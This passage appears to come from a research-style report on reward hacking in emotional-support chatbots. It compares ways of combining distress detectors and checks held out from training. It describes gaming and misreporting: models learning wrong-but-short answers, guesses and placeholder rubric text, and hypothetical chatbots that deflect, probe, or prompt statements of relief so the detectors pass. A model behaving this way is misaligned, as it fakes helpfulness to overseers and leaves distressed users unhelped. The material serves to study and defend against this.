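Suppose the grieving user has decided that nobody can help but doesn't want to seem rude. They answer every question about the call in detail and end by writing that they will talk to their sister, though they don't intend to. The topic never shifts, the messages are deep, and none of them looks like a compliance reply. All three detectors wrongly pass the conversation because they all depend on what the user chose to write. This is a *shared error*, a mistake that several detectors make on the same conversation.

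Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a formula from survey statistics to show how much averaging helps. Suppose there are J detectors, the error of each has variance σ², and the average correlation between two detectors' errors is r. Then

variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + r(J − 1)/J)

If r is 0, the detectors make unrelated mistakes, and if r is 1, they always err together. Dividing σ² by this variance gives the effective number of detectors:

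effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

Three detectors whose errors correlate at r = 0.7 count as 3 / 2.4, or 1.25, independent detectors. Ten count as about 1.4, and adding more can never raise the total above 1 / 0.7, or 1.43. But three detectors with r = 0.1 count as 2.5. A developer would therefore gain more from three detectors with dissimilar errors than from ten with similar ones.

Language models that judge the same items tend to make similar errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but the expected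 number would have been less than one if their errors had been independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of such gaps between real and simulated panels, even with access to the correct answers.

The models are now old, and people often disagree about the items. However, the effective number stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 across several tasks where the panel's accuracy ranged from 69% to 93%, so better judges may not be much more independent.

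The three distress detectors might do better than Kohli's panel because each measures something different. Nobody appears to have measured how correlated their errors are. A developer would need conversations in which the user's real state is known, and would have to repeat the measurement as the model changed.

Training could make the detectors' errors more correlated. Suppose each of three detectors independently misses 20% of suppressive conversations. All three would miss only 0.8%. But those conversations escape every penalty, so training could make them more common until all three detectors miss most of the remaining suppression. Wong and colleagues found that uncorrelated errors can matter more than accuracy measured before training when a monitor is used during training.

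### How search exploits the remaining error

Averaging makes errors smaller, but a search for high scores selects the replies with the largest favourable errors. Afrin and Shihab analyse a simple case in which a model writes K replies and a program keeps the one with the highest average score. If v is the variance of the average error and extreme errors are no more common than in a bell curve, the selected reply's score overstates its quality by, on average, at most

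√(2 × v × ln K)

plus any constant error that affects all replies to the prompt equally. The table gives this bound for three detectors, each with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Replies to choose from | Errors correlated at 0.7 | Errors correlated at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 256 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Choosing from 256 replies with the less correlated detectors gives the same bound on the overstatement as choosing from 16 with the more correlated ones. Less correlated detectors therefore allow a search over more replies before the bound reaches a given size, but the bound still rises as the number of replies grows.

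Reinforcement learning may do worse than the table suggests. The bound assumes that errors stay equally well behaved throughout the search, but training changes the model and can move it towards replies that the detectors score especially inaccurately. Afrin and Shihab caution that their result doesn't cover training in which this assumption fails.

They also tested real judges on school maths problems. A small model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five judges scored them. Averaging the five scores picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the test problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge, though the difference could be due to chance. Taking the lowest of the five scores did about as well, at 10.8%. None of the rules they tried was reliably better than the plain average at finding correct answers. Averaging did reduce how much the winning score overstated quality. The model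 that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the judges had few correct answers to find. In a separate audit, four judges counted as only about 1.5 independent judges.

### Why agreement between detectors is not enough

Afrin and Shihab prove that a developer can't identify shared errors from the scores alone, even by looking for odd patterns. Two conversations can illustrate their argument. All three detectors give the first 0.9 and the second 0.6, where higher scores mean fewer signs of suppression.

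| | True quality | Shared error | Score from every detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If the detectors are right** | | | |
| First conversation | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Second conversation | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **If the detectors share an error** | | | |
| First conversation | 0.6 | +0.3 | 0.9 |
| Second conversation | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.6 |

The scores are identical in both cases, but a different conversation is better in each. Any calculation that uses only the scores gives the same answer in both cases, so it can't determine which case is true. The general proof adds an arbitrary amount to a reply's true quality and subtracts the same amount from every detector's error, which leaves every score unchanged.

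Disagreement between detectors is still useful because it can reveal mistakes that only one of them makes. If the topic-shift detector gives a conversation 0.9 and the depth detector gives it 0.2, a person could review it. But if a model has learned to evade all the detectors, they will agree, and a developer who reviews only disagreements will never see those conversations. To find a shared error, the developer needs evidence outside the scores or an extra assumption about how the detectors fail.

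### Averages, harmonic means and minimums

An average lets a high score on one signal offset a low score on another. The table shows invented scores for topic, compliance and depth, in that order. The *harmonic mean* is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals.

| Conversation | Scores | Average | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solicited relief | 0.95, 0.95, 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
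| Honest engagement | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Evasion that satisfies all three | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Averaging favours solicited relief over honest engagement, while the harmonic mean and the minimum favour engagement by a wide margin. The harmonic mean also directs training towards the weakest signal. Raising the depth score from 0.10 to 0.30 would lift the harmonic mean of the first conversation from 0.25 to 0.55, whereas raising one of the 0.95 scores to 1 would barely change it.

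*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly simply adding rewards together can work. The researchers trained a model on maths problems with equal rewards for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because the model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. As these became more common, fewer groups of replies contained a correct answer that training could reinforce.

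Yuan and colleagues reduced the problem by giving more weight to rewards that were low, unstable or no longer improving. Average accuracy on three sets of test problems was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with fixed equal weights, and 60.7% after training with this method. But their accuracy reward compared answers with known solutions. If the lagging signal were a flawed depth detector, the same method would put more pressure on the model to exploit the detector's flaws.

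A small fixed weight on the easy signal may not be enough either. The advantage formula given earlier subtracts the group's average reward, but many training procedures then divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose none of eight replies engages with the user's trouble, and four of them earn a calm reward of 0.1 while the others earn 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. They would be the same if the calm reward were 1 instead of 0.1. The small weight therefore has no effect in such groups, where the model most needs to learn something other than calming the user.

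Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, tested this on maths problems by adding a reward for negative answers, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. With the small model Qwen3-1.7B, every weight they tried between 0.1 and 0.5 eventually led to nearly 100% negative answers, though smaller weights took longer. The larger Qwen3-4B avoided the problem at a weight of 0.1, so a weight that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

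### PERM

*PERM*, the reward that Shi and colleagues used in their preliminary empathy experiment, applies a harmonic mean to emotional support. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, based it on a psychological theory that treats empathy as a cycle between a supporter and a person seeking support. As in Shi and colleagues' experiment, a judge model scores both the trained model's analysis of a message and its reply. Its three scores cover the two perspectives:

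- **Resonation (supporter):** whether the analysis identifies the person's feelings, their causes and any unspoken needs.
- **Expression (supporter):** whether the reply conveys that understanding in a warm and natural way.
- **Reception (seeker):** whether the person would probably feel understood and supported.

The reward is the harmonic mean of these scores minus a penalty. Because one low score pulls the harmonic mean down sharply, a warm reply based on a poor analysis earns little, as does a cold reply that follows a good analysis. The penalty is based on the view of an imagined bystander, who looks for repetition, flattery, factual errors and needless length.

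Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 examples. Its overall score on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence that a language model marks out of 100, rose from 60.1 to 66.6. Training it with a general-purpose reward model instead raised the score to 62.3. Participants in a 68-person study preferred the trained model's empathy to the original's in 62.5% of comparisons on everyday conversations and 68.8% on the benchmark scenarios.

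The researchers also removed one part of the reward at a time. Without the bystander penalty, warmth rose from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20, but pragmatic emotional intelligence, one of two measures of interpersonal skill, fell from 13.4 to 12.5, and the overall score fell to 64.9. So the penalty appears to have kept the model from gaining warmth at the expense of other skills. This is the closest measured example of one transcript signal restraining another in emotional support.

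These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the harmonic mean. GPT-4o-mini supplied all the scores used in training, so they may share its errors. Training again stopped after a single reply. Shi and colleagues' model remained extremely sycophantic after training with this reward, which suggests that the reward's scores can rise while a fault that none of them strongly penalises persists.

### When a rule demands every signal

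A harmonic mean or a minimum can't help with the third conversation in the earlier table, which gets 0.85 from every detector. Any rule that gives more reward for higher scores will rank it above honest engagement at 0.65. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem covers this case, in which evasion does better than real effort on every feature.

Such an evasion can be simple. Suppose the chatbot asks the grieving user to describe the morning they heard the news, and then what they felt. After two painful answers, it writes, "It must feel lighter to have told someone, doesn't it?" The user replies, "Yes, a bit lighter. Thank you for listening." The chatbot has stayed on the subject, and none of the replies looks like compliance. If the three user messages score 2, 3 and 1 for depth, their average is 2, above the cut-off of 1.5. The last message is also calm. The chatbot has combined displayed disclosure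 with solicited relief, which satisfies every signal without helping the user work through the guilt.

Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in a minimum rule. They gave models one reward for correct maths answers and another for answers under 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They trained on whichever reward was lower, so a reply had to be both correct and short to earn anything. Qwen3-4B learned to skip the working and guess, using about nine tokens per answer. About one guess in five was right, so guessing earned much more reward than the long solutions the model originally wrote. But it solved only 21.9% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 63.4% for a model trained on correctness alone.

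A strict rule also makes false alarms more harmful. If three detectors each wrongly flag 5% of good conversations, independently of one another, requiring a pass from all three would penalise about 14% of good conversations. A considerate chatbot that recommends a comedy because the user asked for one might score 0.95 on two signals and 0.10 on depth. The harmonic mean of its scores would be 0.25, the same as for solicited relief.

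Li and colleagues propose trusting one signal, the *anchor*, and giving credit for the others only when the anchor is satisfied. With one other signal and their default settings, the reward is

reward = anchor × (1 + other signal) / 2

where each signal is 0 or 1. A correct but long answer earns 0.5, a correct short answer earns 1, and a wrong answer earns nothing however short it is. With this rule, Qwen3-4B solved 58.1% of the problems, and its answers were 44% shorter than those of the model trained on correctness alone.

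In a support chatbot, the anchor could be a judgment of whether the user made progress on the trouble they disclosed. Calmness would count only if they had, so a soothing change of subject would get no reward. But this relies heavily on the anchor being accurate. Li and colleagues' anchor was a check against known answers or software tests, and no transcript signal measures a person's distress as reliably.

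Their method for choosing an anchor could also pick the wrong signal here. It trains a copy of the model briefly on each signal alone and chooses the signal that changes the model least, on the theory that exploiting a flaw usually requires unusual behaviour. The method chose correctness in every experiment. But chatbots already reassure people readily, so training for calmness might change a chatbot less than training it to stay with a difficult subject, and the method could then make the calm score the anchor. This is an inference. Li and colleagues caution that a small change doesn't guarantee that a signal matches what the developer wants.

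### Rubric Dropout

A developer could train on a changing subset of the signals. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with rubric criteria in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions, with an average of 27 to 30 criteria per question. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers during training. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to separate test questions. The stronger judge's scores did not affect training.

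Without dropout, the two judges' scores on the medical test rose together at first. The stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. A constant difference in strictness couldn't explain why one score fell as the other rose. Late in training, many answers consisted mostly of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. The pattern matches Mahmoud and colleagues' earlier finding that a weak grader's scores can keep rising while a stronger panel's scores don't improve.

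*Rubric Dropout* removes a new random 30% or 50% of a question's criteria at each training step and rewards the model only for the rest. It scores all 16 answers to a question on the same reduced rubric, since otherwise an answer could score higher just because its criteria were easier. Tests always use the full rubric.

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The table gives the stronger judge's results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

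| Criteria dropped | Fall from peak by step 600, science | Average over steps 400–600, science | Average over steps 400–600, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 points | 50.4% | 28.2% |
| About 30% | 18.0 points | 56.8% | 29.2% |
| About 50% | 16.4 points | 57.4% | 30.1% |

Peak scores were similar with and without dropout, so its main benefit came later in training. In the medical experiment, dropping 60% of the criteria worked slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished between answers also worked worse than leaving the weights unchanged. Almost every result comes from a single run, so small differences could be due to chance.

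Yang and colleagues suggest that dropout makes narrow tricks less reliable. Suppose one answer leads its group by 3 points because of a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of three criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers lead by 1.5 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 0 or 3, while the second's is usually 1 or 2. The first answer's noisier reward might slow the learning of a habit that satisfies only one criterion. The researchers offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

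Dropout works less well if several criteria measure nearly the same thing. If two criteria both reward a tidy structure and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear in only 25% of steps. With three such criteria, all disappear in only 12.5%. In the remaining steps, at least one still rewards tidy structure. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a whole, so that all the near-duplicates disappeared 50% of the time.

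At the same overall dropout rate, this raised the stronger judge's average by 0.8 to 2.8 points across six combinations of subject and model size. The largest gain, in the medical experiment with the 4-billion-parameter model, is doubtful. The researchers ran only that experiment twice, and in the earlier pair of runs the grouped version did 1.1 points worse.

There are only three distress detectors, compared with 30 criteria. The detectors for disclosure depth and compliance replies also partly overlap, because an answer like "ok, thanks" does badly on both. Dropping them separately would often leave one active. Dropping them together would leave only the topic-shift detector, and smoothed deflection would earn full reward at those steps. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that this risk is real. They adapted dropout to two rewards by removing the easier one half the time, and the effect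 on correctness ranged from almost no loss to near-total collapse, depending on the model and the reward.

A developer could split the detectors into many narrower questions, such as whether the chatbot asked about the missed call and whether the user added a new thought about it. This would be closer to the conditions in which dropout helped. But if the same language model answered all the questions, it could still make the same mistake on many of them.

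### Signals that pull against each other

Two signals are most useful together when the easiest way to raise one lowers the other. The table applies this to the running example. Its entries are inferences from how the signals work, since no published experiment appears to have trained a model against these combinations.

| Evasion | Topic shift between turns | Disclosure depth | Compliance replies | Calm at the end | Further signal that might expose it |
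|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed deflection | passes | fails | passes | high | Distance from the first important disclosure |
| Displayed disclosure | passes | passes | passes | low | No new view of the trouble, or pressure to continue |
| Solicited relief | passes | fails | passes | high | A leading question before the statement of relief |
| Disclosure followed by solicited relief | passes | passes | passes | high | No new view, and a leading question |

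Calmness and depth are probably the best pair of signals to combine. Neither would be safe alone, but each penalises the easiest way of gaming the other. A chatbot that deflects to make the user sound calmer gets shallower messages, while one that asks for painful details to increase depth usually makes the user sound more upset.

This pair of signals has two weaknesses. Strictly requiring calm throughout the conversation would discourage honest engagement, which can upset people for a while. If only the last message counts towards calmness, the chatbot can draw out deep disclosures first and then prompt a statement of relief, as in the last row of the table. The developer could ignore relief that the chatbot prompted and credit calmness only when the user also expresses a new view of the trouble or a next step. The chatbot would then need to change how the user talks about the guilt, which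 is harder than getting a "yes".

Topic shift and depth are a weaker pair. Together they can catch smoothed deflection, but displayed disclosure satisfies both, so the developer would have to add a signal against excessive probing, such as a penalty for continuing after the user hesitates.

Combining depth with compliance replies adds little, since both mostly reward longer and more personal answers. Topic shift and compliance replies don't oppose each other much either, because a chatbot can stay close to the user's latest message and still get a friendly reply of more than a few words. Smoothed deflection and solicited relief can therefore each pass both checks.

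Adding the signals in the last column would make evasion harder, though a chatbot could still lead the user to a kinder view of the missed call. If doing this convincingly took as much skill as helping the user reach a view they believed, evasion would lose much of its advantage. But the user who promised to talk to their sister only out of politeness would still pass all of these checks.

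## Checks from outside the training signal

A week after the conversation, someone could ask the user who promised to talk to their sister whether they did and how they have been since. The answers might show that the user had only been polite. Such answers are an *outside anchor*, evidence of the user's state from outside the scored conversation. If the developer also leaves them out of the reward, they are a *held-out signal*, a measure used to check the policy but not to train it.

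### What makes a check useful

An anchor can be wrong about many individual users and still be useful, as long as its mistakes differ from the detectors' mistakes. Someone who has come to terms with the missed call might still report a bad week because of a toothache. That error is unrelated to how politely the person writes, and errors like it mostly cancel out over hundreds of users.

Three detectors whose errors correlate at 0.7 count as 1.25 independent ones, by the formula for correlated errors given earlier. Adding a fourth detector of the same kind would raise this to only 1.29, while adding an equally accurate measure whose errors are uncorrelated with theirs would raise it to 1.95.

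The chatbot should also be unable to change the anchor except by changing how the user is doing. A rating that the chatbot requests fails this condition, because the chatbot can praise the user before asking. A questionnaire that another service sends a week later comes much closer to meeting it, although the chatbot could still tell users to remember how far they have come. Since the detectors' scores alone can't reveal an error they all share, a developer needs at least one measure that roughly meets both conditions.

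### Asking people later

Answers to standard questionnaires can contradict what a transcript suggests. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

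The text version looked best in the transcripts. On average, 47% of its messages were empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. It ignored users' boundaries in 3% of messages, compared with 14% for the engaging voice, and people disclosed more to it. But for the same amount of daily use, people in the text groups ended the month slightly lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot than people in the voice groups. A developer who had the transcripts but not the questionnaire results would probably have chosen the text version.

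These differences were small, and the advantage of voice faded with longer daily use. None of the questionnaires measured distress about a particular problem. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues caution that holidays or the season could explain the slight fall in loneliness over the month. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that loneliness fell over a semester even in its control group, though it fell faster in people who used an AI wellbeing app.

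*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, a 2026 trial by Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, randomly assigned 254 adults who had been through a breakup to either a chatbot conversation of about 20 minutes or surveys alone. The table shows the average fall on a breakup distress scale among those who answered each time.

| Time of questionnaire | Chatbot | Surveys alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 7 days | 9.2 points | 3.7 points | 5.6 points |
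| After about a month | 9.8 points | 7.3 points | 2.6 points |

Without the comparison group, a developer might have credited the chatbot with the whole 9.8-point improvement, though most of it also occurred without the chatbot. Menzel and colleagues also cite a study of 12 single-session digital programmes for depression, in which nearly all produced an immediate improvement but only two still had an effect after four weeks. People's reports just after a session can therefore differ from their later reports, even if nobody has trained a model to solicit statements of relief.

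The trial's design would need changes before it could serve as an anchor during training. The researchers gave the chatbot each user's initial questionnaire answers to personalise the conversation, and showed those users a "recovery score". A model in training might use such answers to target whatever the questionnaire measures. The one-month questionnaire was safer because the researchers used separate survey software that displayed no score.

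### Missing and careless answers

Almost a third of the participants in the breakup trial (32.7%) did not complete the questionnaire after seven days, and they may differ from those who did. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which people whose depression did not improve stopped completing the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, sooner than those who improved. The data came from the Brighten study, which *Dynamic Indicators of Adherence and Retention in Digital Health Studies* (2024) describes as two smartphone-based trials with 2,193 participants in total.

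Suppose 50 of 100 users improve, and 40 of those 50 answer a later questionnaire, but only 20 of the other 50 do. Of the 60 who answer, 67% report improvement, although the true figure is 50%. The developer can at least calculate limits for the true figure, which is 40% if none of the 40 missing users improved and 80% if all of them did.

A model can influence the anchor by affecting which users answer. If deflection makes disappointed users less likely to answer, the share of answers reporting improvement can rise without anyone feeling better. A developer should therefore track how many users answer as well as what they say, and could offer to pay a random sample of those who don't answer to do so.

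Some of the answers users do give are unreliable. Tieleman and colleagues had a language model compare 750 users' PHQ-9 scores with their conversations on Ash, a mental health app. The model found direct evidence against the score in 10.1% of cases, and in 33.3% of cases where the score indicated minimal depression. About 7% of users had chosen the same response for every item, which may mean they answered carelessly.

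Tieleman and colleagues, who all work for the company that makes Ash, trained a model to estimate questionnaire scores from conversations, which could fill in missing scores. On 422 new users, its estimates correlated with the real scores at 0.67 and were off by about 4 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 27. That might be accurate enough to compare large groups, but for one person the average error is nearly as large as the 5-point change that counts as clinically meaningful.

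Even an accurate estimate of this kind is not an outside check, because the estimator reads the chatbot's messages as well as the user's. A chatbot trained while the estimator is in use could change the estimate through its own wording. Tieleman and colleagues cite a related problem in models that detect depression from clinical interviews. Many of those models were accurate because they relied on the interviewer's scripted prompts rather than on what the patients said.

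### What people do next

Later behaviour avoids some of the politeness in questionnaires, but almost every behaviour has both a reassuring and a worrying explanation.

| Later behaviour | If the chatbot helped | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| The user returns with the same concern | They trust it and want to continue | The concern is as bad as before |
| The user never returns | They no longer need it | They gave up on it |
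| The user returns often about anything | They find it useful | They have come to depend on it |
| The user seeks help from other people | It encouraged them to | It failed them |
| The user follows its advice | The advice was good | The advice was merely persuasive |

A user's silence is especially hard to interpret because most people stop using these apps anyway. *Designing for the Moment* (2026) cites a median retention of 3.9% after 15 days across several mental health apps. If retention is that low, the grieving user's absence is weak evidence that the guilt has gone.

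Users returning often can be a bad sign. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to versions of one model every weekday for four weeks. The versions differed in how strongly they behaved like someone seeking a friendship. Over the month, 23% of participants became sadder about ending their conversations even as they came to like the model less. This pattern was more common with the friendship-seeking versions, which also increased people's intentions to seek AI companionship.

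*Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) describes an experiment in which people given more sycophantic chatbots became less satisfied with in-person contact but were more likely to return to the chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of Character.AI users in which those who stayed more socially engaged with chatbots tended to have lower wellbeing about a year later. This doesn't establish that chatbot use lowered their wellbeing, since unhappy people may rely on chatbots more. Also, only 439 of the 1,182 original participants answered the second survey.

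Contact with other people is a more promising measure, but it depends on more than how a conversation went. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely and saw more people in person. In 7.7% of their written reflections, they described turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. If a chatbot's users ask their friends for less help, the chatbot may have solved their problems or taken the friends' place. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so these results may not apply to people in distress.

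That study also shows why a developer might prefer recorded behaviour to people's descriptions of it. Two weeks after the trial, the group that had stopped using AI for 14 days reported using it less than the other group did. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' recorded use did not differ significantly.

The best behavioural evidence is probably what the user did about the trouble they disclosed, such as whether the woman took her questions to the doctor or the grieving user talked to their sister. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) mentions research in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. A chatbot could therefore persuade users to take a step that doesn't help, so the developer would also need to ask how that step turned out.

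### Trained readers

People can also read a sample of the conversations that the detectors have scored. Their judgments can serve as a held-out signal, but not a fully external check, because readers and detectors see the same text. A careful reader may notice a leading question that the detectors missed, but will probably believe the user's promise to talk to their sister, as the detectors did.

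Checks by untrained readers may not be enough. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly 9,000 replies by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. The model answered each post in three ways: with no special instructions, as a close friend, and as a therapist. The friend and therapist replies were both more soothing than the ordinary ones. But the friend was more likely to endorse the user's view of what had caused the trouble or who was to blame, while the therapist more often offered another way to see it.

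The researchers then gave 94 adults a checklist and asked them to assess 90 of the replies. Two annotators from a university counselling programme independently assessed 60 of those replies and agreed on 30 instances of endorsement. A majority of the lay raters who read them caught 18 of the 30, or 60%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. On a scale from 0 to 4, the lay raters scored the friend's and the therapist's helpfulness nearly the same, at 2.87 and 2.78.

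Endorsement differs from suppression, and agreeing that someone has been treated unfairly can be kind. Endorsement matters most for displayed disclosure, where a chatbot might agree with the grieving user that they let their father down. If lay raters miss endorsement about 40% of the time and like the reply just as much, a developer who checks a policy against their preferences could miss it too. However, the raters judged first replies to strangers' posts, so the study doesn't show what distressed users notice in their own conversations.

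Annotators can still disagree after training. The two annotators' agreement was 0.80 for soothing but only 0.40 for endorsement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer would need several readers per transcript and a rubric with worked examples. The readers should not know which version of the chatbot they are reading or what score it received.

Language models could do much of this reading more cheaply. For endorsement, two judge models in the study reached agreement of 0.63 and 0.65 with the annotators' average. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues report in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, a wider test of chatbot behaviour, that the majority of their experts agreed with an automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. But nobody had trained the models in these studies against the judges, so agreement could be lower for a policy in training.

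Human reading also seriously intrudes on users' privacy, since these conversations include some of the most intimate things people write. For the observational study that accompanied the trial with MIT, OpenAI ran automated classifiers over nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions so that no employee had to read them, according to its *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The system kept only the classifications, not the conversations. The full report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), also describes a survey of more than 4,000 users. A developer could classify every conversation automatically and ask a small number of users for permission to read theirs, though users who felt let down might refuse more often.

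OpenAI found that emotional use was rare overall and concentrated in a small group, so averages over the whole platform can hide it. If 1% of conversations involve distress, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them. The developer should therefore sample conversations in which the user's first message shows distress, because the chatbot had no chance to influence that message.

### Simulated users whose distress the tester sets

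With a simulated user, the tester can decide how distressed the character really is. The program can then compare this hidden state with what the character writes:

suppression gap = fall in expressed distress − fall in hidden distress

Suppose hidden and expressed distress both start at 70 out of 100. After an engaging conversation, hidden distress falls by 22 to 48 and expressed distress falls by 25 to 45, so the gap between the two drops is 3. After a deflecting conversation, hidden distress falls by only 2 to 68, but expressed distress falls by 55 to 15, so the gap is 53. A separate judge should rate the expressed distress without seeing the hidden score.

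The test is informative only if some characters can sound calm while they still feel bad. They might agree with leading questions or write "ok, thanks" when they give up. Others should feel better but stay curt, so the tester can see whether the detectors wrongly flag them.

According to *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, simulated users without special instructions tend to disclose their problems clearly and accept support within a few turns. The researchers asked eight experienced counsellors to play difficult clients in conversations with existing systems, then based a simulator on what the counsellors did. Its settings control how much the simulated user engages, resists and discloses, and how tersely they write. A separate controller chooses the user's emotion before each message. Each time, there is a 30% chance that it must choose one more negative, frustrated or resistant than the last.

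The researchers tested 17 systems on 50 cases and compared the results with those for a simulated user without these settings. GPT-5.4 did best overall but scored only 1.82 out of 5 for keeping the difficult users engaged and 1.52 for improving their mood. Those scores were 63% and 69% lower than with ordinary simulated users. The main results score whole conversations and do not compare the emotion the controller chose with the one the user expressed. But the simulator keeps the chosen and expressed emotions separate, so a tester could adapt it to measure a suppression gap.

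A language model that updates a character's hidden state, as in RLVER, may overestimate how much kind words help. The tester could instead specify what would help each character. For example, the grieving user's guilt might fall only if the chatbot helps them think about the missed call. A chatbot is less likely to meet such a condition by accident, but the tester has to know what helps.

*When Seekers Are Hard to Help* also warns that its simulator may simplify or exaggerate real behaviour. It covers only Chinese conversations and excludes high-risk users. A large suppression gap in simulation is therefore a good reason to investigate a policy, but a small gap is not evidence that the policy helps real people.

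### What each signal can catch

The table compares these signals with the transcript detectors. Its entries are inferences from how each signal works, and they assume that the user's distress persists.

| Signal | Smoothed deflection | Displayed disclosure | Solicited relief | How a model could game it | Delay | Missing answers | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three transcript detectors | Often, through depth | Rarely | Often, through depth | Draw out painful details, then prompt relief | None | None | Automated reading |
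| Later questionnaire | Likely | Likely | Likely | Coach users, or put off those who are unhappy | Days to weeks | Many, and not at random | Links health data to chats |
| Return with the same concern | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Discourage return, or keep users busy with other subjects | Days to weeks | Most users never return | Tracks users over time |
| Seeking help from people | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Tell everyone to seek help | Weeks | Many, if it relies on surveys | Reveals users' lives and relationships |
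| Trained readers | Likely | Likely | Likely, if the prompting is visible | Write transcripts that look helpful | Days | Users who refuse permission | People read intimate conversations |
| Simulated users with hidden distress | Likely | If the characters can be pressed to disclose | If the characters can agree out of politeness | Learn what works on the simulator | Hours | None | No real users |

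The results of a later questionnaire don't depend on how the chatbot suppressed the distress, so the questionnaire can detect evasion by any of the three routes but can't identify which one the chatbot used. People who read the conversations can identify the route, and they need far fewer conversations, but they have to recognise the evasion. Combining a questionnaire with readers is therefore better than using two questionnaires or two groups of readers.

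### Testing a policy during training

A developer could combine the signals in this order:

1. Before training, decide which signals will contribute to the reward and which will stay held out.
2. Save a frozen copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals, including one from before training.
3. Score every checkpoint on both sets of signals.
4. Plot the scores and look for a point where the training signals keep improving and the held-out signals don't.
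5. Read the conversations on which the signals disagree.
6. Replace any held-out signal that has influenced training.

Frozen checkpoints let the developer compare early and late versions of the model fairly, by randomly assigning consenting users to one or the other during the same week. If the developer instead surveyed users as training went on, a fall in wellbeing might be due to the approach of winter. The developer should first check each version with simulated users and trained readers, so that nobody in distress has to talk to one that failed those checks.

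The training run described earlier, with a penalty weight of 0.5, shows what the curves might look like. Suppose 60% of users feel better a week after an engaging conversation, and 40% after a deflecting one.

| Checkpoint | Average reward | Conversations flagged | Engaging conversations, according to readers | Users who feel better after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.48 | 44% | 50% | 50% |
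| Engagement at its peak | 0.575 | 15% | 70% | 54% |
| End of training | 0.70 | 10% | almost none | 40% |

Both held-out signals rise and then fall, so the best checkpoint is the middle one, even though the reward and the flags keep improving.

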